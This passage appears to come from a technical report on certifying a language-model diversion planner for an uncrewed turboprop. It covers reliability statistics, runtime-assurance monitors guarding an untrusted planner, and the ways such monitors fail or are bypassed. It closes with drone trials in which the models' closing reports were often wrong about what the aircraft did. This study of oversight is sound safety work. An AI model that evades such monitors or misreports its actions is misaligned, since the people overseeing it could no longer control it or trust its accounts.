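In one set of drone trials by Ramos Silva and Burke, the system refused in all 62 attempts. The exact formula, which is slightly more accurate than 3/n for so few trials, gives an upper limit of 4.7 percent on the failure rate. The result is therefore compatible with a system that fails to refuse about once in 21 attempts.

The same bound applies to flight hours. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, an applicant needs about three billion failure-free hours, which a thousand aircraft flying without pause would take about 340 years to log. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.74/n and the flying time to about 540 years, provided nobody changes the planner in response.

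### The case against measuring ultra-high reliability

Two papers from 1993 argue that no statistical technique avoids this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli begin with plain testing. Their target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

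They then consider reliability-growth models, which fit a curve to the fall in a program's failure rate as engineers remove its bugs. For one program with six recorded bugs, the curve reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. Estimates for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Redundancy could make failures much rarer, but testing cannot establish that redundant programs fail independently. If three programs vote, and each fails independently once in a million executions, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Suppose instead that each program fails once in 100,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no coincident failure, and engineers who inferred independence from that result would claim a failure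 rate over 300 times too low. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, coincident failures among 27 versions of one program were far more common than independence predicts. An applicant who let three language models vote on a diversion would also be unable to show by testing that they fail independently.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief that evidence can change. They calculate that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. A development method's good record doesn't add much. If the method has succeeded on all ten past projects, the expected chance of success on the next is 11/12, or 92 percent. Combining the two kinds of evidence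 increases confidence, but not nearly enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate differs between systems and changes with technology. It therefore has to be worked out for each planner. They reject the view, which many readers took from their earlier paper, that the limit is fixed at a figure such as 10⁻⁴ per demand.

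### How much testing prior evidence can save

The Bayesian replies draw on what an assessor usually knows before testing begins. A complete set of prior beliefs is difficult to justify, so *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed a way to work from an expert's partial beliefs. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that a failure rate is below some figure, and then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that statement.

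*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. The 3/n rule requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95 percent confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. With the method, an assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. An assessor who is 10 percent confident of this needs 476 million, because the method also takes the assessor's doubt into account.

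When the prior belief concerns a rate far below the one to be shown, their result simplifies to:

trials needed ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / p

Here θ is the prior confidence and p is the failure rate that the applicant wants to rule out. At 90 percent confidence, the numerator is 0.75 instead of 3, which cuts the testing to a quarter and would reduce the thousand aircraft's 340 years to 85. At 50 percent, the numerator is 2.94, so the testing barely decreases. At 95 percent, the formula requires no testing, but only because the assessor already has the confidence that the test was meant to provide.

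The prior confidence therefore needs a good source. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. On the turboprop, that subsystem would be the software that checks each plan, so the confidence would apply to the whole system and not to the language model. For conventional software, another possible source is good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini regard as evidence that a program may contain no faults at all. Nobody could believe this of a language model already known to make mistakes.

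### Counting decisions instead of hours

The most useful exception for a planner in Butler and Finelli's paper is for systems that receive inputs infrequently. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target, but one that receives a single input a day would need 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They set these slow systems aside because their concern was flight controls, which receive inputs constantly, but the exception applies to a diversion planner.

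Suppose again that a diversion is needed once in 10,000 flight hours and that every bad choice has the effect in the first column below. The permitted rate of bad choices per diversion is then 10,000 times the permitted rate per flight hour. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, which together would need 300 diversions a year.

| Failure condition | Permitted per flight hour | Permitted share of bad choices | Failure-free diversions needed | Time for the fleet to meet them |
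|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 | About 30 | 5 weeks |
| Catastrophic, smallest aeroplanes | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 years |
| Catastrophic, large aeroplanes | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,000 years |

The table has no row for a minor condition because the target for that condition would allow more failures than there are diversions. Even the largest number in the table is manageable in simulation, since one computer taking ten seconds per plan could generate 300,000 plans in 35 days.

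The advantage depends on how rarely the planner makes decisions in which a mistake would be dangerous. If it also chose headings and altitudes ten times an hour, with the same consequences for a mistake, the applicant would need 30 billion decisions without a failure.

### Why trials of a language model count for less

The figures in the table assume that trials are independent. A thousand runs of one prompt on a repeatable planner count as a single trial. Rewordings of a scenario tell engineers more, but they still tend to pass or fail together. Suppose engineers write ten versions of each of 300 scenarios, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction then applies:

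3,000 trials / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 545 independent trials

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to test runs that may not be independent. In its model, the chance that a run fails can depend on whether the previous run failed, and the assessor states how confident they are that the runs are dependent.

The trials must also resemble real operations. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that engineers have no way to convert it into a figure for another. Scenario writers tend to work from known accidents and lists of faults, while a real emergency may combine a fault, a weather remark and a closed runway in a way nobody listed. Such a combination can stay hidden for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software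 systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. If a planner misreads a combination that occurs in one diversion in 10,000, a perfectly representative test of 3,000 diversions has a 74 percent chance of missing the problem. Misreadings at that rate would be acceptable if they led to a hazardous condition, but ten times too frequent if they led to a catastrophic one.

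Finally, the trials must all concern the same planner. New weights, an edited standing instruction or a different number format could each change its choices. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, so confidence in a fix has to come from a new period without failures. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old record is worth to a new version of a car, after 69 million fatality-free miles with the old one:

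| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |

The last figure exceeds the 69 million that the old version needed because the assessor had strong prior confidence in that version and was less confident about how the new one compares. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that every software version needs some road testing. An applicant who finds a mistake in a planner after years of trials must therefore either keep the mistake or lose much of the evidence from those trials.

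### Simulation, shadow operation and service experience

Simulation supplies the most trials. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that faster computers have made far longer tests feasible since 1993, but they explain that it is then uncertain whether the simulator is accurate and whether each output is judged correctly. A pilot who spent five minutes judging each of 300,000 plans would need 25,000 hours. A program could judge them quickly, but if it ignored standing water as the planner did, it would pass every plan with that mistake.

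To put a number on this doubt, Littlewood and Strigini suggest assuming that a system will always fail if an assumption behind its assessment is false. An assessor who is 99 percent sure that the simulation and the judging are sound must then allow for at least one bad diversion in 100, however many plans the computer generates. This is well within the allowance for a major condition but uses up the whole allowance for a catastrophic one on the smallest aeroplanes. A hazardous condition would require more than 99.9 percent certainty. Assuming certain failure is deliberately pessimistic, but an applicant who wants to relax that assumption has to show how wrong the simulation could be.

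In shadow operation, the planner receives live data on crewed flights, but its plans go only to a recorder. The inputs are real and arrive in their true proportions, which removes the largest doubt about simulation. The drawbacks are the slow rate in the table's last column and the difficulty of judging the results when the planner and the crew disagree. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a similar problem with a car's safety monitor in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed otherwise, so engineers must estimate the outcome with a model that may be wrong. Similarly, the landing tests a shadow planner's choice of airport only if the crew chose the same one. Engineers must simulate the cases where the choices differ, which are the ones they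 most need to understand.

The recorder also needs to capture what kind of mistake the planner made. Salako and Muhammad show that logs with only failure counts can lead an assessor to make dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor is trying to be cautious. For the turboprop, engineers should record needless diversions separately from cases where the planner chooses a runway the aircraft can't stop on.

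Service experience is the best evidence because the planner's decisions take effect, but it exposes people to failures that testing has not ruled out. Operators can limit the exposure by starting with a few aircraft and adding more as the record grows. Other researchers have formalised this approach for self-driving cars. A 50% chance of repeating a failure-free period is a reasonable basis for extending a trial gradually, but not for equipping a whole fleet at once. The first stage still needs a separate justification, so gradual deployment suits a planner whose mistakes are harmless or will be caught by something else.

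### Two recent proposals

Software assurance normally avoids failure rates, but Pai (2025) argues in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that an applicant can assign a failure rate to a trained model. The model's mistakes are systematic, but they occur with some frequency because the inputs that trigger them do. Pai demonstrates this on a network that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs during taxiing.

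The failure condition is minor, and the safety assessment allows the network to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The system examines twelve images of each sign and issues a warning if the network finds the sign in at least six. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the system meets the target even with a rather inaccurate network. Pai calculates that checking the network's error rate closely enough would take 26,393 independent samples.

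Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is the weak point, because successive images of one sign are much alike. He uses it to set the requirement but says that engineers must not rely on it when verifying the result. If snow on a sign made the network miss all twelve images whenever it missed one, the system would fail on one sign in ten, about 2,000 times as often as calculated. A planner is closer to this case, because it makes one choice per diversion and asking it twelve times would mostly repeat the same reasoning. Pai's method is still useful for planners, because it requires the applicant to derive the permitted share of bad plans from the aircraft's safety assessment before testing starts.

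*Bounding the Black Box* proposes that an authority set a maximum failure probability and a range of inputs, and that the developer then sample the model's behaviour within that range. The developer needs no access to the weights, which would suit the buyer of a commercial model. The method makes small random changes to an input and records the model's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely each time. If these scores follow a bell curve, the developer can estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did during the test. This appears to avoid the 3/n bound, but only by assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

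Language models often violate that assumption. When the researchers introduced typing errors into text, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still close, at 94.44 percent against a true figure of 94.61 percent in one case, but that difference of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times as large as a probability of 10⁻⁹. The proposal also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error that holds for any distribution. At 99 percent confidence, a margin of 10⁻⁹ would take over two billion billion samples. The paper sets that target in its worked example, a car's emergency brake, but reports no measurements that meet it.

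For a planner, the proposal would be more realistic with a target such as one bad plan in 100. The certificate would cover only the stated range of inputs, and the developer would have to repeat the sampling after each significant update. The certificate would also show only that small input changes rarely change the planner's choice, which is not enough if the original choice was wrong.

### The severity classes that testing could support

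Testing alone could show that a planner is reliable enough if its failures are minor, and probably if they are major. About 30 failure-free diversions would meet the numerical target for a major failure condition, and a few hundred would leave a margin for correlated trials and imperfect judging. Besides the test results, the applicant would need DAL C development evidence or an accepted substitute.

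Testing could barely demonstrate the reliability required for a catastrophic condition on the smallest aeroplanes. It would take a year of flawless shadow operation by a thousand aircraft with an unchanged planner, and the authority would have to accept that their diversions resembled those of a small private aeroplane. For a hazardous condition, ten years of such operation is possible in theory, but few developers would leave a model unchanged for that long. For a catastrophic condition on a large aeroplane, the fourth premise is correct, and only prior evidence from something other than the language model could change that.

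Current models would fail these tests long before the number of trials required became the obstacle. The best model in AeroCopilotBench failed 27 percent of its emergency runs, while even the major target allows only one bad diversion in ten. A better planner could realistically aim to show that at most one plan in 100 is bad, which takes about 300 failure-free trials. On a large aeroplane, that failure rate would be useful only if a monitor caught nearly all of the remaining bad plans.

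## How a trusted monitor can guard an untrusted planner

A monitor can make up for an unreliable planner where conventional software can calculate the danger and the aircraft can still escape it, so the fifth premise, that a monitor cannot do this, is wrong in those cases. Such monitors already keep fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Some dangers in a diversion plan, such as running out of fuel or overrunning a short runway, are equally easy to calculate, but others depend on judgements that no simple program can make. Even with a perfect monitor, aviation's rules for assigning assurance levels would remain an obstacle.

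### The parts of a runtime assurance system

Runtime assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture for control systems, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. A complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, runs the system until it nears the limit of safe operation, when a simple, verified controller takes over. Sha applied the idea to aerospace in 2001, according to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the standard that followed.

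That standard is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269. ASTM International wrote it with drones in mind, though parts may suit crewed aircraft. It applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, either because of its algorithms or because its supplier has no records to show.

| Part | Task | On the turboprop |
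|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work, without assurance | The language-model planner |
| Input manager | Checks data before the assured parts use it | Compares the fuel gauges with the fuel the engines have burned |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft is heading for an unsafe state | Checks each plan, then the aircraft's fuel and position as it flies the plan |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Connects either the planner or the recovery function to the autopilot |
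| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Flies to the supervisor's default airport |

The designer sets an outer limit, which is the boundary of safe operation, and an inner limit, which is the threshold at which the monitor intervenes. While the aircraft stays inside the threshold, the planner's commands go to the autopilot. When the aircraft crosses it, the monitor selects a recovery function and the switch disconnects the planner. The monitor may reconnect the planner if the recovery brings the aircraft back inside the threshold; otherwise, the recovery function keeps control for as long as necessary. The system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer limit.

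All of this works only in conditions where the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM calls those conditions the coverage of the system:

coverage = conditions that some monitor covers ∩ conditions that some recovery function covers

A monitor that reliably detects severe icing adds nothing to the coverage if the aircraft has no way to escape the ice. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer has to close any gap in coverage with new monitors or recovery functions, or else prohibit operation in the uncovered conditions.

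Ramos Silva and Burke list two differences between their drone system and F3269. They did not develop their monitor to a level set by a formal safety assessment, and it mostly refuses bad commands instead of handing over to a recovery function. Refusal is often enough for a quadcopter, which can keep hovering. A turboprop needs a recovery function, because if its monitor just kept refusing unsuitable runways, the aircraft would continue towards its original destination with one generator and less and less fuel.

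A large advantage of this design is that it should make a language model easier to replace. Normally, an applicant who replaces a model can no longer use much of the test evidence gathered on the old one, but ASTM intends F3269 to allow upgrades of the complex function with few changes to the approval. This works best if the applicant assumes in the safety argument that any plan might be bad, because a new model then can't be worse than the applicant has already allowed for. ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed function, and a planner that the monitor had to override on every flight would be of little use.

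### When the monitor has to act

The monitor must switch to the recovery function early enough for that function to keep the aircraft inside the outer limit. It must allow for wherever the aircraft could be when the recovery takes effect, whatever the planner commands before then.

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 m/s straight towards a geofence, a boundary it may not cross. The system needs 0.5 seconds to detect the problem and switch, and the drone can brake at 3 m/s².

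distance needed = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

= 15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 3) = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m

The monitor must therefore act at least 45 metres before the fence. At 30 m/s, it would have to act 165 metres before the fence, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At the original speed, if the switch took one second, a monitor set to 45 metres would let the drone overshoot the fence by 7.5 metres. For this reason, ASTM requires the designer to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

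The 45-metre figure is also correct only if the drone's speed stays constant during the delay. If the planner can order the drone to accelerate at 3 m/s² until the switch takes effect, the drone reaches 16.5 m/s and needs about 53 metres. The designer can either allow for the longer distance or have conventional software enforce a speed limit that the planner cannot change.

A turboprop can't stop in the air, so it has to turn to avoid a boundary straight ahead. At 100 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, its turn radius is about 1.8 kilometres, so it needs at least that much room, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

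Fuel is usually what limits a diversion. Suppose the turboprop has 900 kilograms left, burns 400 kilograms an hour and must land with 300 in reserve, so it can fly for another 90 minutes. The default airport is 30 minutes behind it, and the planner has chosen an airport 40 minutes ahead. In still air, flying on for t minutes and then returning to the default airport takes t + (30 + t) minutes, which reaches 90 when t is 30. After 30 minutes, the default airport can no longer serve as the recovery, and the aircraft is still ten minutes from the planner's airport. The monitor must therefore establish by then that the airport ahead is usable, or turn the aircraft around.

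The monitor has to keep recalculating the turning point after it first checks the plan, because a headwind, a fuel leak or a closed runway could each move that point earlier.

### How often the combination fails

An accident requires an unsafe proposal from the planner and a failure to stop it:

accidents per hour = unsafe proposals per hour × chance that the monitor or the recovery fails when needed

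If the planner makes one unsafe proposal every ten hours and the target is one accident in ten million hours, the second factor can be at most one in a million:

0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

The monitor and the recovery function share that allowance. If each gets half, the monitor can miss one unsafe proposal in two million, and the recovery function can fail once in two million attempts.

Testing could not easily confirm such figures. By the 3/n rule, the monitor would have to stop about three million unsafe proposals without a miss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its failure probability is no higher than one in a million. At the planner's natural rate of unsafe proposals, that would take 30 million flight hours. Engineers can speed this up in simulation by writing unsafe plans themselves, which is easier than writing realistic emergencies. They can check that the monitor rejects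 a runway that is 200 metres too short without knowing what would lead a model to choose it.

Most of the trust in the monitor's software has to come from conventional development, which suits a program as simple as one that compares landing distance with runway length. The one-in-a-million figure can include hardware faults, sensor errors and the chance that the aircraft brakes worse than the designer assumed, but not design errors, because a DAL is not a failure rate. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) write in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that engineers have used runtime monitoring with some success, but that it is hard to assess properly how well it works.

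Undetected failures of the monitor's hardware could use up the whole allowance. Suppose the hardware fails once in 100,000 hours and only a test before each five-hour flight would reveal the failure. The average chance that it has already failed at any given moment is then 10⁻⁵ × 5/2, or 25 in a million, which is 25 times the allowance. A complete self-test every minute would reduce that chance to less than one in ten million.

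### Independence and partitioning

The formula for the combined rate is correct only if its second factor is the rate at which the monitor misses the planner's actual mistakes. An applicant who instead uses the monitor's miss rate on unsafe plans in general is assuming that situations that mislead the planner are no more likely than others to mislead the monitor.

Even a small violation of this assumption can greatly raise the accident rate. Suppose one in a thousand unsafe proposals results from a false runway report that the monitor also uses. The monitor misses all of these, and still misses only one in a million of the rest. The accident rate becomes about 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times the target.

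Identical software is another common cause of failure. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work in critical systems, notes that the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants' digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use differently designed systems. Conventional code works very differently from a language model, so a monitor written in it is unlikely to make the same reasoning mistakes as the planner. The monitor can still share the planner's data, computer and power supply. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, EASA's draft calls for an oversight system independent of the AI in both function and technology.

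An early edition of the FAA's circular on system safety defines independence more simply, as isolating systems so that the failure of one does not cause the failure of another. For software, engineers achieve this by partitioning. If the planner and the monitor share a computer, the hardware stops the planner from writing to the monitor's memory, and the operating system gives each program fixed time slots, so a planner stuck in an endless loop cannot delay the monitor. Running the planner on a separate computer makes independence much easier to argue and also solves the timing problems of shared processors.

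Partitioning does not protect the monitor from what the planner sends it. A plan with 10,000 waypoints, or with text where the monitor expects a number, could crash a badly written monitor. In F3269's architecture, the complex function's output therefore passes through the input manager first, so that the monitor receives only values of the right type and range.

The power supply matters particularly on the turboprop, where the emergency is a generator failure. The monitor and the recovery function should be on the circuits that the remaining generator always supplies. The ice protection might leave too little power for the planner's computer, in which case the aircraft flies to the default airport without a plan.

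Conventional software on the aircraft would probably collect the fault messages, fuel state and weather and turn them into the planner's prompt, and developers may be tempted to reuse that code for the monitor. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) warns that a monitor fed by a learned function's own preprocessing depends on code that may have lower assurance than the monitor. The applicant must then either raise that code to the monitor's assurance level or give the monitor its own route to the original data.

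### The assurance level of a guarded planner

ARP4754B contains the general principles for assigning assurance levels when one part guards another. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* notes that SAE moved the detailed assignment from the standard's table of levels to ARP4761A. The revision mainly aligned the two documents and left larger changes for later, so the limits in the previous edition presumably still apply.

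Suppose the authority classifies a bad diversion as catastrophic, which calls for DAL A. If an accident requires two independent parts to fail, the rules let the applicant develop one of them less rigorously. According to Fenn and colleagues, when runtime assurance is used around a learned function, the monitor, switch and recovery function need DAL A, and the learned function can drop to DAL C but no lower. The applicant can take this reduction only once. If it has already lowered the planner from A to C because a supervisor also checks the plans, it cannot use the monitor to justify lowering the planner again.

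For a catastrophic failure condition, no level would satisfy both this floor and the DAL D limit in EASA's draft. If the same two-level gap applies to a hazardous condition, for which the guard needs DAL B, the planner could meet both limits at DAL D. The draft would still require that the planner contribute to no hazard above a slight degradation.

F3269 sets no such minimum, so the complex function may have no assurance at all. Nagarajan and colleagues write that the parts around it must have the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Preventing the accident therefore depends entirely on the guard, as it does on the lenient reading of EASA's draft, whereas under the aircraft development rules it depends on both the planner and the guard, so both need some assurance.

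An applicant for the turboprop would want the authority to accept the second approach, since it makes the planner's level irrelevant. But section 25.1309 allows no single failure to be catastrophic. If the applicant claims nothing for the planner, the authority can treat bad plans as a normal part of operation, like bad weather, and consider what happens when the monitor fails. A single monitor would then be unacceptable, however well developed, and the applicant would need a second independent means of stopping a bad plan, such as another monitor on separate hardware.

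Fenn and colleagues add two requirements for the reduction to DAL C. The guard must detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions, and no failure of that function may disable the guard. They think partitioning can meet the second requirement, but they doubt that any guard can meet the first for a learned function, or that such a function can reach DAL C. A diversion planner's failures are especially hard to detect because some of its wrong plans are physically safe.

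*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study that NASA and the FAA requested from industry, examines whether runtime assurance could replace some conventional assurance. It applies the method to the combined flight and engine controls of a hypothetical electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. The agencies' request suggests they take the idea seriously, but the study does not make runtime assurance an accepted means of compliance.

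### Precedents

The best-known precedent is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, which ASTM uses as a worked example. The untrusted function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system continuously predicts one or more escape paths from the aircraft's position, speed and bank angle, and compares them with a digital map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to run out of escape paths, an autopilot takes control, flies the escape and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots' lives. Engineers have since adapted the system to light aircraft and drones.

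This is strong evidence that a simple monitor can protect an aircraft from a pilot whose decisions nobody can predict. The system needs only the location of the ground, not an assessment of the pilot's flying. The terrain stays where the map shows it, and climbing away is nearly always the right response. Choosing a diversion airport is harder to monitor because the relevant conditions can change and no one response is nearly always right.

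Learned agents have flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, in tests by the Air Force and the research agency DARPA. In 2023 they fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agents but never had to during the dogfights. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a safety pilot as the usual "catch-all" recovery function in flight tests of autonomous vehicles. The X-62A flights therefore provide little evidence about a turboprop with nobody on board, because a pilot can respond to dangers that no engineer listed.

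Drones provide precedents for using a monitor without a pilot. In a German Aerospace Center project on low-altitude cargo delivery, the monitor ends the flight if the drone breaches its geofence, so that it comes down before reaching a populated area. This works because a drone with no one aboard can crash in a field without endangering people on the ground, but crashing would be a poor recovery function for a large freighter.

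NASA's design is closer to what a diversion planner needs. The monitor that Ancel and Johnson (2022) describe runs independently of the autopilot, assesses several kinds of risk at once and predicts when the aircraft will break a limit. It then chooses from a set of contingency actions and reports its findings and actions to the remote pilot. Ancel (2024) reports several flight tests of the monitor on small drones. An equivalent for the turboprop could keep a list of usable airports, remove each one as fuel or weather rules it out, and intervene before the list is empty.

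The Safety Net design for compressed collision-avoidance tables gives a stronger guarantee. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* tests it with networks for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Engineers run each network on every entry in the original table and store its mistakes in a smaller correction table. In flight, the computer checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the data and the correction table supplied the rest, so the combined output matched the original table at every point. Together, the network and correction table took up almost a thousand times less space than the original for the turning advice and over ten times less for the vertical advice.

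Even a very bad network would be safe in this design, since it would only need a larger correction table. But the guarantee applies to the points in the table and not automatically to the states between them. The real collision-avoidance tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than those tested. The method cannot be used for a language-model planner because nobody has a table of correct diversions to compare it with. It could work for a small diversion model trained to imitate a conventional planning program, if the program's inputs form a grid that engineers can search completely.

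An FAA-sponsored project examined runtime assurance and other methods between September 2021 and September 2024. Its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), assesses runtime assurance and contingency management as ways to reduce risk, and calls for better methods of handling uncertainty in learned models. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, and further research on real-time monitoring and on how people and AI work together. The report thus supports developing runtime assurance but does not treat it as a finished solution. A second FAA-sponsored report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026), uses the overarching properties to build a safety argument for a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway.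 Engineers can specify that task far more precisely than the choice of an airport.

### Hazards that nobody specified

A monitor checks only what its designers thought of. The turboprop's monitor might check every plan against runway length, fuel, terrain and forecast icing, and still approve an airport that turns off its runway lights at midnight unless someone calls ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of a system's hazards. In a project on machine learning, AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, explicitly asked under what conditions a Simplex architecture cannot work.

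Supporters reply that designers need to list the ways the aircraft can come to harm, which is much easier than listing the mistakes a model can make. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety. This reply is convincing for flight into terrain, because the monitor can detect a descent towards a mountain without knowing why the planner chose it.

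The reply is weaker for diversions, because the list of things that can make an airport unsuitable is long and partly local. A conventional diversion program would have the same gaps, but its designers would know which facts it uses. A language model might choose an airport for a reason that no conventional program would use, and so reach gaps in the monitor that a simpler planner never would.

Language models could help lengthen the list. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes using them to translate written requirements into candidate rules for a monitor. A model could, for instance, read thousands of airport notices and suggest conditions that the engineers had missed. Ferrando insists that building and enforcing the monitor must remain formal, meaning that the rules are precise enough for mathematical analysis. Engineers would have to check each suggested rule before adding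 it to the monitor, but a bad suggestion made on the ground would waste only their time.

### Sensors that the planner and the monitor share

Separate sensors would prevent one false reading from misleading both the planner and the monitor, but they may also give the monitor poorer data. Fenn and colleagues cite an argument by Jha and colleagues that the monitor should use the main system's inputs because the main system will always have better sensing. The dispute is mainly about cameras and similar sensors. The turboprop's monitor needs fuel, position and weather data, for which independent sources often exist.

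The monitor can compare the fuel gauges with the starting fuel minus what the engines have burned, satellite position with inertial navigation, and a runway report with recent rainfall. When two sources disagree, it can assume the worse value. Comparing sources is harder for icing over a remote area, where every available forecast may come from the same weather model. The monitor then has to use a wide margin, so it will reject some good plans.

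The monitor needs a source of information independent of the planner's own confidence. *GURU* points out that a learned model's uncertainty estimates become less reliable when its inputs differ from its training data, which is when an independent check is most needed.

### Needless interventions

A monitor with wide margins will sometimes take over when nothing is wrong. ASTM explains that in ground collision avoidance, an overly cautious threshold makes the system a nuisance to pilots and interferes with the mission, while one that is not cautious enough can let the aircraft break its safety limit. F3269 advises designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between the complex function and the recovery.

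False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. If the planner makes one unsafe proposal every ten hours and the monitor intervenes needlessly once an hour, ten of every eleven interventions are false alarms. A supervisor may then start overriding the monitor, even when a proposal is unsafe.

Every needless recovery also carries a risk of its own, which the formula for the combined rate leaves out:

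additional accidents per hour = needless recoveries per hour × chance that a recovery ends in an accident

If one recovery in 100,000 ends in an accident, one needless recovery an hour adds 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, a hundred times the target of 10⁻⁷. The added risk may be negligible for a drone that only has to stop and hover, but not for an aircraft that has to make an unplanned landing on a short, wet runway.

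False alarms are a much smaller problem for a planner that acts only in emergencies. If the turboprop needs a diversion once in 10,000 hours and the monitor wrongly rejects one good plan in 20, it causes a needless recovery once in 200,000 hours. The monitor can therefore be strict about plans. A monitor that runs throughout the flight must be much less strict, because it has many more opportunities for false alarms.

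### Phases of flight with no safe recovery

In some situations, the monitor has no recovery function to switch to. A quadcopter can usually hover or land, but for the turboprop, holding uses fuel and, in icing conditions, adds ice that the aircraft can't fully remove with one generator. After the turning point, the aircraft can no longer return to the default airport. During the last seconds of a landing, suddenly changing the plan may be more dangerous than following almost any plan the planner could have produced.

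ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage. This is reasonable for the planner, though it would be absurd for the whole aircraft, which has to land. During take-off and from a fixed point on the approach, conventional software can stop accepting new plans and continue with the last one the monitor approved. This has little downside, because the planner takes seconds to reply and would not be useful in those moments.

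The stretch between the turning point and the new airport is more difficult. In the fuel example it lasts ten minutes, during which the runway ahead could close. The monitor can reduce the risk by allowing the aircraft to pass the turning point only if it can still reach two suitable airports. Over an ocean or the Arctic there may be only one, and the monitor would then turn the aircraft back towards the default airport even when the planner's choice was better.

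## What flight tests of language-model planners have found

A monitor can protect an aircraft only if the planner cannot bypass it, and a supervisor needs accurate information about what the aircraft has done. Ramos Silva and Burke tested both conditions in what appears to be the largest flight study of language-model planners. In 1,037 scored trials, nearly all simulated, the limits outside the models' reach always held, but the models' reports were often wrong. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a language model planned the flight of a passenger or cargo aircraft.

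### How the researchers ran and scored the trials

The models flew drones through a server program that offers them 98 commands and queries. The server checks each command against limits such as a geofence and a maximum altitude, then passes it to ArduPilot or PX4, two open-source autopilots. For each mission, every model received the same paragraph of plain-English instructions, with no worked example. The test program gave no further help, so every command came from the model.

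The researchers scored each flight from telemetry, the server's log and a recording of the messages to the autopilot, none of which the model could alter. They stored the model's closing report separately and compared it with what the aircraft had done.

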